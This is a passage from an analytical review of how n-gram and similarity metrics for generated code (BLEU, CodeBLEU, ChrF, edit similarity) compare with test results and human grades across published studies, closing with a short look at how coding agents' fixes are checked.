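By a rough calculation from the r of 0.162 and the spread of the scores, the average correct answer scored about 4 points higher than the average wrong one on a 0 to 100 scale. In a separate test, Naik replaced the variable names in the answers with generic ones, which does not change what a program does, and the mean score fell by 3.2 points. Renaming the variables therefore lowered the score by about three quarters of the gap between correct and wrong answers. The comparison is approximate because the mean score before renaming was 88, against 79 for the full set of answers.

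### A high AUC with a different meaning

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) report higher figures for BLEU in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. To find out whether models reproduce the logic of functions from their training data, they gave OLMo-3-32B, an open model, the beginnings of functions it had been trained on and compared its continuations with the originals. Across six datasets in five languages, BLEU had an AUC of 74 to 83%.

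The AUC here measures how well BLEU separates continuations that behave mostly like the original function from those that don't, which is different from separating correct programs from wrong ones. An AI coding agent wrote ten inputs for each function and ran both the original and the continuation on them. A continuation counted as a match if it behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs that worked, so a function that gave wrong answers on two of ten inputs could count as a match. The comparison also covered printed output, error messages and changes to files, so a function that returned the right values but printed a different message could fail.

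The model had also seen the reference during training, and some of its continuations were near-copies of it. Near-copies have a high BLEU and usually behave like the original. BLEU's AUC would probably be lower for a model writing new code, because it would have no memorized reference to copy.

Even with an AUC of 83%, BLEU gives many false alarms when matches are rare. In one of the Python datasets, 89 of 4,510 continuations (2%) matched. With a cutoff that only 1% of the non-matching functions exceed, BLEU finds 29% of the matches. That is about 26 true matches and 44 false ones, so only 37% of the functions above the cutoff behave like the original. The best alternative that Meeus and colleagues tried was asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the two functions were equivalent. At the same false-alarm rate, it found 68% of the matches, or about 60.

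### Different curves with the same correlation

None of these coefficients shows how the share of correct programs changes with the score. The table gives four ways it could change, assuming equal numbers of programs score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

| Score | Steady rise | Jump at the top | Jump at the bottom | Fall at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
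| 50 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 70 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 90 | 70% | 90% | 60% | 40% |

In all four cases, half the programs are correct and r is 0.28. Spearman's coefficient, τ and the AUC are also the same in all four, with an AUC of 66% if a tied pair counts as half. But the share of correct programs is between 0 and 40 percentage points higher at a score of 70 than at a score of 30, depending on the case. In the last column, programs that score 90 are less likely to work than programs that score 30, as could happen if many high scores came from near-copies with a one-token bug.

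A correlation near zero has the same problem. The r of -0.03 for BLEU at O0 rules out a strong, steady rise in pass rate with BLEU score, but the pass rate could still rise over one part of the score range and fall over another.

None of these studies reports pass rates for each band of scores, which would show how the chance of passing changes with the score. Näumann and colleagues come closest, with box plots of the scores of passing and failing programs. They note that programs scoring above 90 often failed and programs scoring below 70 often passed, but they do not say how many programs were in each range.

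Meeus and colleagues report results for something like a single top band of scores. They flagged functions as near-copies if their BLEU was at least 75, and 66.9% of the flagged functions did not behave like the original. About a third were therefore right, if matching the original on 80% of inputs counts as right. This figure comes from a search for memorized code, where similar comments and boilerplate can raise the score, so it can't be used as the pass rate of ordinary generated programs.

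Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, which would make about 32,800 programs with both a BLEU score and a test result. That is enough to plot the pass rate for each band of BLEU scores, separately for easy and hard tasks.

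## Scores compared with test results, model by model

Researchers mostly use average scores to compare models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (2025), for instance, reports higher BLEU and CodeBLEU scores for DeepSeek and Claude than for GPT-4o and Gemini. Averages could still rank models correctly even if the score often puts a wrong program above a correct one, because scoring errors on single programs may cancel out over hundreds of them.

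### Six directions of translation

*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) introduced TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. The 852 test functions come from a programming site that publishes solutions in all three languages. A translation counted as correct if it gave the same output as the reference on every test input.

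| Direction | BLEU | Pass rate | Identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 97.0 | 80.9% | 24.7% |
| C++ to Java | 85.4 | 60.9% | 3.1% |
| C++ to Python | 70.1 | 44.5% | 6.7% |
| Java to Python | 68.1 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Python to C++ | 65.4 | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| Python to Java | 64.6 | 24.7% | 0.8% |

Lachaux and colleagues call BLEU "relatively flat" and conclude that it does not correlate well with the pass rate, but their own figures don't support that. BLEU ranks the six translation directions in exactly the same order as the tests do, a match that would occur by chance once in 720 tries. The linear correlation between BLEU and the pass rate is 0.98, or 0.95 without the two highest-scoring directions.

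BLEU's scale doesn't match that of the pass rate. Between the bottom row and the C++ to Python row, BLEU rises by 5.5 points and the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Over the next 27 points of BLEU, the pass rate rises by only 36 more. A straight line fits all six rows to within about six percentage points, but it reaches a pass rate of zero at a BLEU of about 46. A translator with a BLEU of 65 gets between a quarter and a third of its functions right.

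All six rows come from one model, but the target languages differ. Each language has its own tokenizer, and the Python one counts indentation as tokens, so a BLEU of 70 in Python may not mean the same as a BLEU of 70 in Java. Comparing only directions with the same target avoids this problem, and BLEU and pass rate still rank the directions in the same order for all three targets. However, the difference in pass rate per point of BLEU varies. With Python as the target, a 2-point difference in BLEU goes with a 9.5-point difference in pass rate, while with C++ a 32-point difference in BLEU goes with a 49-point difference in pass rate.

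The exact-match rate is a worse guide than BLEU here, since it puts four of the 15 pairs of translation directions in the wrong order. TransCoder translated 60.9% of the C++ functions into working Java, but only 3.1% of its translations matched the reference exactly.

### One model at fourteen stages of training

小原, 佐藤 and colleagues (2022), in *Transformerベースのコード生成モデルにおける自動テスト評価手法の提案*, reached the opposite conclusion about exact match. They trained a model to turn Japanese descriptions into short pieces of Python and measured it at 14 points between 1 and 30 passes through the training data, which gave them versions ranging from useless to good. To test an answer, they ran it and the reference on the same randomly chosen values, up to ten times. The answer passed if at least four runs matched and none differed. The table shows seven of the 14 versions.

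| Training passes | BLEU | Exact match | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 57.0 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 60.7 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 68.4 | 31.3% | 31.9% |
| 10 | 75.5 | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| 15 | 84.2 | 76.8% | 74.3% |
| 30 | 91.4 | 89.6% | 83.0% |

BLEU never ranks one version above another that passes more tests. But the first 25 points of BLEU come with almost no working code, while the rise from 60.7 to 75.5 comes with a 52-point increase in pass rate.

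Part of the steep stretch comes from how the two metrics count an exact copy. After six passes, the answers that were not exact copies had an average BLEU of roughly 58, assuming that the exact copies averaged 97.7, the score the references get when compared with themselves. When such an answer becomes an exact copy, the pass rate counts one more success, but BLEU gains only about 40 points on that answer. The average for the remaining failures also fell, to about 42 after ten passes and 35 after twenty, probably because the model fixed its near-misses first, leaving the answers furthest from the reference.

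Exact match stayed within a point of the pass rate through the first ten passes and within seven points after that. 小原 and colleagues conclude that it can substitute for testing, because their model almost never wrote a correct answer that differed from the reference. TransCoder did so most of the time, so the conclusion can't be general. The tests 小原 and colleagues used also made exact match and the pass rate more likely to agree. To keep the testing software from crashing or drawing charts, they replaced many library functions with stand-ins that return the text of the call, and 76.8% of the tests used one. The outputs of two correct answers that use different calls would then fail to match.

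Still, the scale problem had already misled them. Three candidate models for their beginners' programming assistant had BLEU scores of 71.4, 74.7 and 90.4, and exact-match rates of 32%, 48% and 85%. The lower two BLEU scores looked good enough, and they sometimes used those models for their faster answers. They report that users had a much better experience once they chose the third model.

### Harder problems and a smaller model

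Ranking models by BLEU does not always give the same order as ranking them by test results. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 0.1B, which has about a twenty-seventh as many parameters.

| Problems | BLEU, GPT-2 0.1B | BLEU, GPT-Neo 2.7B | Solved, GPT-2 0.1B | Solved, GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 26.8 | 27.1 | 1.00% | 3.90% |
| Interview | 29.7 | 29.1 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
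| Competition | 30.2 | 29.3 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

GPT-2, the smaller model, has a higher BLEU score than GPT-Neo on the interview and competition problems. Its mean over all 5,000 problems is also higher (29.2 against 28.7), although it solved only 20 of them and GPT-Neo solved 56. Neither model solved any competition problems, but GPT-Neo passed more of the individual tests on them (6.5% against 4.4%). On the introductory problems, GPT-Neo's BLEU score is higher by only 0.3 points, although it solved almost four times as many as GPT-2.

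The BLEU gaps between the two models are less than a point, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report whether chance could explain them, so it is safer to conclude that BLEU could not distinguish the models.

"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" does not explain why BLEU rises with difficulty, but program length and boilerplate are plausible causes. Contest problems usually ask for a complete program that reads its input and prints an answer, so two unrelated solutions may share lines such as `n = int(input())`. Easier problems more often ask for a single function, which may be so short that no 4-gram matches and the score is close to zero. A longer program gives a common 4-gram more places to match. Each APPS score is also the best match over many human solutions, so a problem with more solutions has more chances of a high score by coincidence.

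Length cannot be the whole explanation, because scores in *PROBE* fall as the problems get harder, even though its harder problems have longer reference solutions. Every PROBE problem requires a complete program, so boilerplate appears at all levels and makes up a larger share of the short, easy programs. That would fit the boilerplate explanation, but neither study tested it.

### Six models in four languages

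The strongest evidence in favor of average scores also comes from PROBE. Six models each wrote five programs for each of 1,651 problems. PROBE scored each program with CodeBLEU against up to 250 correct solutions per problem and kept the best match. The CodeBLEU weights were 0.4 for syntax, 0.4 for data flow and 0.1 for each n-gram part. PROBE reports that CodeBLEU was "broadly aligned with functional correctness at the model level". The table averages its figures for Python, C++, Java and C.

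| Model | Tests passed | CodeBLEU | N-gram part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.0% | 60.3 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.3% | 60.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 42.0% | 54.8 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 39.8% | 55.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.5% | 54.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34.3% | 52.8 | 17.0 |

The six models form 15 pairs in each language, or 60 in all. CodeBLEU orders 50 of the pairs as the tests do, ties on 5 and reverses 5. The n-gram part alone orders 41 as the tests do, ties on 7 and reverses 12. So CodeBLEU carries information about how models rank on the tests, and more than plain n-grams do.

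CodeBLEU orders 50 of the 60 pairs of models correctly, but 32 of those 50 compare GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini with one of the four weaker models, which pass far fewer tests. It gets only 18 of the other 28 pairs right. GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate is 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Gemini's in every language, but CodeBLEU puts it one point ahead in Python, one point behind in Java, and level in C++ and C. The n-gram part of CodeBLEU puts Gemini ahead in all four languages, by four to six points.

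The differences in score are also small, as in the translation experiments. The best and worst models in the table are 34 points apart on tests but 7.5 points apart on CodeBLEU. When Huang and colleagues evaluated concurrent Java programs, most models scored between 45 and 58 on CodeBLEU, and two Mistral models with very low pass rates still scored 47 to 50.

CodeBLEU does worse at comparing languages than at comparing models. The six models passed 48% of tests in Python and 46% in C++, yet their average CodeBLEU was 50 in Python and 62 in C++. Anyone who read the scores as measures of correctness would conclude that these models are much better at C++. PROBE's designers suggest that Python allows more ways to write the same thing, and that the larger number of C++ references makes a close match more likely.

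Another PROBE experiment is closer to what developers do when they improve a model. When a program failed, the designers gave the model an error message and up to two more attempts. Pass@1 rose by 5 points on average and by 7 points for Qwen2.5 14B, but CodeBLEU hardly changed. Most repairs were small, such as adding a missing import, so they changed few of the tokens or subtrees that CodeBLEU compares.

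### Two studies that measure something else

Two other results, one against BLEU and one for it, do not compare the BLEU scores of generated code with test results, though they sometimes seem to settle the question.

Namavar, Nashid and Mesbah (2021), in *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Program Repair*, trained models to fix one-line JavaScript bugs and varied the format the models used to read and write code. For bugs with a wrong operator, labelling names and literals instead of splitting names into parts raised BLEU from 11.3 to 30.0 but lowered accuracy from 28.6% to 20.2%. A model that wrote its fixes as syntax trees had a BLEU of 60.0 and an accuracy of 16.6%. Another, which wrote the types of the operands instead of the operands, had a lower BLEU (50.9) but an accuracy of almost 100%.

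These reversals are real but have little to do with whether code works. "Accuracy" here means that one of up to 25 suggestions was identical to the expected fix, while BLEU is for the top suggestion only. The model with nearly perfect accuracy had its first correct suggestion at position 3.6 on average, so its top suggestion was often wrong. The formats also differ in how much predictable text they contain. For example, a tree written out as text repeats the same few node names. Namavar and colleagues offer another explanation, that a two-word answer contained in a four-word reference would score 100, but the brevity penalty limits that score to 36.8. Their figures do show that BLEU scores for output in different formats are not comparable.

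Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, call BLEU "surprisingly useful" for programming tasks. They had a model rewrite a program and then undo the change, up to three times. To check whether the final program still behaved like the original, they ran both on 20 inputs and compared the outputs, rather than the code, once with BLEU and once with a neural measure of similarity. Across eight models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, and after three rounds they ranked the models in the same order.

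This agreement is between two ways of comparing outputs, neither of which uses n-grams from the programs themselves. Hong and colleagues suggest that BLEU works because the outputs are usually either identical or completely different, in which case almost any measure would work. Under their score, a model also gets credit for preserving a program's behavior whether or not the program was correct. The result is a good reason to evaluate code by running it.

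### Why averages can agree when single scores do not

The average score of a model depends on three numbers. If its correct programs have a mean score of $a$, its wrong programs have a mean of $b$, and a share $p$ of its programs are correct, then

$$\text{mean score} = b + p\,(a - b)$$

If two models have the same $a$ and the same $b$, and $a$ is greater than $b$, the model with more correct programs has the higher expected mean. This holds however small the gap between $a$ and $b$ is, and however much the scores of individual programs overlap. The overlap only adds noise, which a larger test set reduces.

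Suppose correct programs score 5 points higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A random correct program then outscores a random wrong one just 57% of the time, so the score is nearly useless for judging one program. But on 1,000 tasks, a model that solves 60% of them will have a higher mean score than one that solves 30% about 95% of the time. If the models solve 52% and 50%, the better one will have the higher mean only 54% of the time.

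Researchers in machine translation have long seen this pattern. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU's correlation with human judgment for translations into English was above 0.9 when comparing whole systems and below 0.5 when comparing single segments. The paper suggests that BLEU may identify bad output but fail to separate average output from good, which is a different explanation from noise. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) supports the noise explanation, because some metrics that did poorly on single replies did much better on whole dialogue systems.

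But averaging does not remove differences in $a$ and $b$ between models. One model may happen to name its variables and lay out its loops as the reference solutions do, which raises the scores of its correct and wrong programs alike. Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 mini on the n-gram part of CodeBLEU must come from something like this, since it passed fewer tests. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking more certain. The same dialogue study found the reverse problem on one dataset, where BERTScore agreed best with people on single replies but ranked the systems poorly.

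How well a metric ranks models therefore depends a lot on which models are compared. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about text summaries, where the usual correlation gives a metric credit for every "easy" pair of systems that are far apart in quality. PROBE's 32 easy pairs are the equivalent for code. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that one system with very high or very low scores can also inflate an ordinary correlation. The 14 training stages in the Japanese study are an extreme case, ranging from a model that gets nothing right to one that gets 83% right.

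Comparisons between good systems are harder. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) notes that in machine translation, BLEU's agreement with human judges drops significantly when only the top systems are left. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) reports that on two datasets, correlations with human judgment shrank as the comparison narrowed to the best few systems, and some became negative. On another dataset, a ROUGE score that counts shared 2-grams stayed highly correlated with human judgment however few systems remained. Some decline is expected from any imperfect metric, because the real differences between the systems shrink while the noise stays the same.

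## Scores compared with human judgment

Programmers grading code can give partial credit to a nearly correct program, but a pass-or-fail test cannot. N-gram scores also give partial credit, so they might match programmers' grades better than they match test results. Evtikhiev and colleagues checked this on two sets of Python tasks.

### Grading one-line programs

The first dataset, CoNaLa, has 472 distinct test tasks, and five models answered all of them. The weakest was CoNaLa's own baseline. Three were versions of tranX, which builds a program's syntax tree step by step. The first version was trained only on CoNaLa, the second was also trained on a much larger set of unchecked Stack Overflow answers, and the third re-ranked its candidate answers before choosing one. The fifth model, Codex, had no extra training on CoNaLa and was given only three worked examples.

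Programmers graded the answers and the reference solutions one at a time, in random order, without knowing where each came from. They used this scale:

- 0: irrelevant to the problem;
- 1: relevant, but it would be easier to write the solution from scratch;
- 2: needs significant changes but is still useful;
- 3: needs a slight change;
- 4: solves the problem.

The paper's introduction gives 12 graders, but its methods section gives 16, split by Python experience into groups of three, six and seven. Those groups add up to 16, so the 12 is probably a mistake. Each answer got 4.49 grades on average, which an algorithm combined into one. The table shows each model's mean grade, multiplied by 25 to fit a scale of 0 to 100.

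| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.37 | 30.97 | 17.51 | 8.74 |
| tranX | 28.58 | 33.02 | 28.30 | 26.69 |
| tranX, more training data | 31.48 | 34.07 | 31.14 | 35.22 |
| tranX, re-ranked | 33.14 | 34.33 | 32.67 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 46.58 | 42.84 | 59.85 |

BLEU gives Codex and the re-ranked tranX about the same score, although the graders gave Codex a mean of 2.4 out of 4 and tranX 1.6. A likely reason is that tranX was trained on CoNaLa's own solutions, so its code resembles their style. ChrF scores Codex ten points higher than tranX. Across the five models, the correlation with the human score is 0.995 for ChrF, 0.89 for CodeBLEU and 0.85 for BLEU, though five models are too few for the exact values to be reliable.

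The relation between BLEU and the human score also looks uneven. From the baseline to the first tranX, BLEU rises by 16 points and the human score by 18. From the first tranX to the re-ranked version, BLEU rises by less than five points and the human score by 13.

The human score is an average too, so it can be the same for a model that is mediocre on every task and one that is perfect on half of them.

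### Eighty models made from five

Five models make only ten pairs, too few to estimate how often a metric ranks models as graders do. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore created synthetic models, using a method from *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021). They replaced the lowest-graded 1% of one model's answers, each with the best-graded answer that any of the five models had given to the same task, to make a slightly better model. They repeated this with seven larger shares, up to 30%, and made worse models by the reverse procedure. Doing this for all five models gave 80 synthetic models, and the comparisons cover 3,321 pairs.

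For each pair of models, one paired bootstrap with 1,000 draws tested the metric's scores and another tested the human grades. The metric disagreed with the graders if only one of the two tests showed a significant difference, or if both did but favored different models. The table shows how often this happened for different gaps between the models' metric scores.

| Gap between the two models | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
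|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 85.5% | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 2.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 17.95% | 16.53% | 8.49% |

BLEU scores and the graders' judgments disagreed on about 596 pairs. In about 365 of these, the graders found a significant difference but the BLEU scores did not differ significantly. Among pairs whose BLEU scores did differ significantly, the disagreement rate was 8%.

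The high rates in the first row are partly a result of how the synthetic models were made. One percent of 472 answers is about five. If a synthetic model has five better-graded answers and is otherwise identical to its original, its mean grade is higher in every bootstrap draw that includes at least one of those five tasks. Only 0.7% of draws include none of them, so the graders' preference always counts as significant. Failing to detect a difference on just five tasks is not a serious error for a metric. All the pairs also reuse the answers of the same five models, so 3,321 pairs are much weaker evidence than 3,321 independent comparisons would be.

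### How large a difference has to be

Evtikhiev and colleagues wanted a metric to agree with the graders at least 95% of the time. No metric did so for CoNaLa gaps of two to five points, so they advise against treating a gap of less than five points as evidence that one model is better. For gaps of five to ten points, only ChrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY met the 95% standard. BLEU disagreed with the graders on 12% of the pairs in that range and met the standard only for gaps of ten points or more.

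The second set of tasks led to a lower threshold. In each task, the model writes a Python class that implements a card from the computer game Hearthstone, based on the card's description. The classes follow a rigid template. Evtikhiev and colleagues left out Codex because it reproduced the reference classes, evidently from memory, which left only two older models, NL2Code and GCNN. Four people graded all the answers to the 66 test cards. Two were experienced players, and the other two learned the rules from manuals and videos.

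| Model | BLEU | ChrF | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCNN | 69.20 | 80.76 | 65.53 |
| NL2Code | 74.52 | 80.60 | 68.18 |

NL2Code scored significantly higher than GCNN on BLEU, but the graders' scores could not separate the two models with 95% confidence. The recommended minimum difference for this set is two points, which is enough for ROUGE-L, ChrF and RUBY but not for BLEU. BLEU disagreed with the graders on 24% of the pairs with gaps of two to four points and 27% of those with larger gaps. Since all the synthetic models come from GCNN and NL2Code, many of the larger gaps probably repeat NL2Code's advantage on BLEU.

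Evidence that does not depend on graders also supports a two-point minimum. On CoNaLa, 398 of the 590 pairs with a BLEU gap under two points showed no significant difference in a bootstrap test on BLEU alone. Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend against claiming an improvement from so small a gap, even when it is statistically significant. They also ask researchers to publish their models' outputs, because a paired test needs the outputs of both models.

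These thresholds depend on the tasks, the models and the size of the test set, so none of them applies generally. A larger gap can still mislead. In the PROBE experiment, Gemini scored four to six points higher than GPT-4.1 mini on n-gram metrics but passed fewer tests.

Roy and colleagues reached similar conclusions about code summaries, which are short English descriptions of what a function does. With 226 annotators, they found that score gains of less than two points did not reliably mean better summaries. For gaps of two to five points, METEOR and ChrF were highly reliable, but corpus BLEU was not. The comparison is useful because summaries are prose, the kind of text BLEU was designed for.

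N-gram scores seem to be better at measuring how similar a code summary is to a reference than how good it is overall. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) compared metrics with two sets of human ratings. For Roy and colleagues' ratings of overall quality, the best n-gram metric had a rank correlation of 0.31, while a Claude model asked to grade the summaries reached 0.47. For ratings of similarity to the reference, METEOR reached 0.75, close to the best metric's 0.81.

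### Grades for single answers

Evtikhiev and colleagues argued that quality might not rise in a straight line with BLEU, but they did not measure the curve. They compared only whole models because they had about 4.5 grades per answer, and the machine translation research they cite called for at least 15. That caution makes sense for deciding which of two answers is better, but it is less necessary for measuring the curve. One can sort the 2,360 answers into bands by score and average the grades in each band, and random errors in the grades would mostly cancel out over a few hundred answers. The grades are public, so anyone could still do this.

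Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, used those grades to train and test a metric that scores code without a reference or a test run. One neural network turns the task description into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the program. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which ranges from -1 to 1. When the training data are test results, training raises the scores of correct programs and lowers the score of each wrong one until it falls below a set margin. When the data are grades, training moves the score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, towards the grade divided by 4.

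The table shows ordinary correlations between three kinds of label and each metric's scores for single programs. In the last column, the label is the share of tests passed on MBPP-Eval, a set of Python programs written by several models. Where the main results include two variants of MATCH, the table shows the better one.

| Metric | CoNaLa grades | HumanEval pass or fail (Python) | MBPP-Eval share of tests |
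|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| ChrF | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| MATCH | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

ChrF and CodeBERTScore agree much better with the graders than with the tests, which would be expected if they measure how close a program came to being correct. Part of the difference could come from the tests' pass-or-fail results, which limit how high the correlation can be. BLEU agrees hardly any better with the graders than with the tests, even though the grades give partial credit, perhaps because many one-line answers share no 4-gram with the reference.

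MATCH does best in every column, but the comparison with BLEU isn't entirely even, because MATCH trained on labels from the same dataset that tested it and BLEU did not. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and if programs for the same task were in both the training and test data, MATCH could partly learn which tasks are easy. On MBPP-Eval, MATCH scored about the same as CodeScore, another trained metric, which had a correlation of 0.58 when it used only the task description and the program, as MATCH does. Ghoummaid and colleagues acknowledge that MATCH tends to give high scores to code with minor typos, and they recommend adding unit tests or compilation checks for production code.

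### What the metrics' designers found

Tran and colleagues graded real translations from Java to C# as well as the output of their permuted model. One developer made 2,250 judgments in about 45 hours, or 72 seconds each. The developer gave 0 to useless code and 4 to code equivalent to the reference. Code in between got 1 if the developer would not be willing to fix it, 2 if undecided and 3 if willing. BLEU's rank correlation with the grades was 0.523 for mppSMT, 0.570 for lpSMT and 0.658 for GNMT, Google's neural translation system. The mean is 0.583, which Tran and colleagues call weak.

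A correlation of that size is still informative, and tied grades limit how high it can be. But ties don't fully explain the low correlation, since RUBY averaged 0.775 on the same translations. Methods with a BLEU of about 75 had grades from 1 to 4, and fully correct methods had BLEU scores from about 50 to 100. With only one grader, it is impossible to tell how much of the result reflects that person's taste.

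RUBY's advantage did not carry over to CoNaLa, where it disagreed with the graders on 19.21% of model pairs, more than any other metric. CoNaLa's one-line programs have little structure for RUBY to compare.

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks, with ten judges rating outputs for 50 samples per task from 1 to 5. They report correlations with the judges' ratings of 0.970 to 0.979 for CodeBLEU and 0.923 to 0.967 for BLEU. Each correlation is between averages for only three or four systems, so almost any metric that ranks the systems correctly gets a high correlation. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.979 in absolute value about 13% of the time. The data therefore can't show that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU.

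They also tried seven sets of weights for these averages and recommended the set that Evtikhiev and colleagues later used, which favors syntax and data flow. It improved the correlation by at most 0.005 over equal weights, measured on the same ratings they used to choose the weights.

Their table of averages is more informative than the correlations. The table below shows the best system on two of the tasks and the worst on the third.

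| Task | BLEU | Exact match | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Java from a description, best system | 26.45 | 20.1% | 3.13 |
| Translating Java to C#, best system | 81.14 | 63.5% | 4.25 |
| Fixing a bug in a Java function, worst system | 90.35 | 3.0% | 1.38 |

In the bug-fixing task, the model receives a faulty function and has to return a corrected one. The correction is usually small, so a model that returns the faulty function unchanged gets a high BLEU score. The judges gave such a system close to the lowest possible rating. With all eleven systems from the three tasks pooled, the correlation with human ratings is 0.03 for BLEU and 0.16 for CodeBLEU.

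### Code that fails its tests but saves work

The best case for similarity scores comes from a study of what programmers find useful. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed 49 professional programmers HumanEval tasks with code from five models, and kept the ratings of 46. The programmers rated whether the code did the same as the reference, how useful it would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix. Their ratings of usefulness and effort correlated at 0.94, so they valued code mainly for the work it would save them.

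Of the 77 programs that passed their tests, 75 got at least 3 out of 5 for usefulness. So did 90 of the 213 that failed, the 42% that Adnan and Kuhn cite. One function that counts even and odd digits failed because it did not handle negative numbers, and taking the absolute value of the input would fix it.

Tests had a correlation of 0.61 with usefulness, edit similarity 0.48 and BLEU 0.36. Dibia and colleagues then combined the first two:

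$$\text{Combined} = \min(1, \; \text{Pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

Pass is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The combined score gives a passing program full credit however different it looks from the reference, and gives a failing one credit for resembling the reference. This removes half of the problem with match-based metrics, because a correct loop no longer loses points for differing from the reference's `update` call. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, which supports using edit similarity, not BLEU.

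Edit similarity also did better than BLEU in *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compared metrics with experts' ratings of programs in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios. It agreed best with the experts over whole datasets, significantly better than BLEU, but had limited power to predict the quality of a single file.

Several features of the study by Dibia and colleagues favor partial credit. Its 42% doesn't represent ordinary output, because the study oversampled problems on which the tests and edit similarity disagreed for the largest model. These made up 30% of HumanEval but two thirds of the sample. The programmers also rated usefulness with the correct solution on the screen, which makes a bug much easier to find. They estimated the effort of a repair without making it, and were asked about turning the code into something similar to the reference, which is close to what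 edit similarity measures.

Even so, edit similarity predicted the effort ratings less well than the tests did, with a correlation of about 0.5 against 0.62. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that when a model-written program fails its tests but is nearly a correct version of a different solution, its distance from one reference is a poor measure of how much repair it needs.

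Developers who have to find the bugs themselves are less pleased with near-misses. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 66% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". More than 49,000 developers took part, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The survey measured frustration, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a near-miss can be better than nothing.

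The combined score also brings back the averaging problem. A model that solves no tasks but has an edit similarity of 0.7 on each gets the same mean, 0.7, as a model that solves half the tasks and has a similarity of 0.4 on the rest.

### Agents that work unattended

The ratings assume that a programmer reads each suggestion before using it. An agent that edits files and runs commands for hours may have no such reader, and then nearly correct code is useful only if the agent can find and fix the error. The defective `bitcount` differs from its reference by one character, so its combined score would be about 0.99, but the program that calls it will hang if nobody notices the fault. A subtle bug can do more harm than an obvious one, because code that doesn't compile stops the work before anyone relies on it.

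How well agents repair code depends heavily on what they know about the fault. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three Claude models on code that broke a project's rules, with 125 runs per model in each condition. A run counted as a repair only if the project still built. Working alone, the models repaired 26%, 46% and 45% of the violations. When they received external findings about the violations, the rates rose to 69%, 90% and 93%. Where the code itself revealed the rule, the models working alone repaired 14 or 15 of 15 cases. Most of these defects are broken conventions or architecture rules, not wrong outputs, so the figures don't carry over directly to functional bugs. But they show that even strong models often leave a defect in place when nothing in the code points to it.

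When an agent gets feedback, researchers can measure directly how much correction its code needs instead of estimating it from similarity. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) gave each of 14 required features 3 points if it worked at the first attempt, 2 if it worked after one corrective prompt, and 1 if it stayed broken. The prompt described only the symptom, so the agent had to find the cause itself. This method gives partial credit for near-misses without reference code, although a person still had to notice each fault.

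Similarity scores also can't evaluate an agent's fix for a new bug, because there is no reference to compare it with. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system that checks each patch in three steps. The test that exposed the bug must now pass, a language model trained as a judge must rate the patch as reasonable, and an automated build must run the tests for other affected parts of the code. The system sends the patch to the team that owns the test only after these checks, and the team reviews it like any other change.
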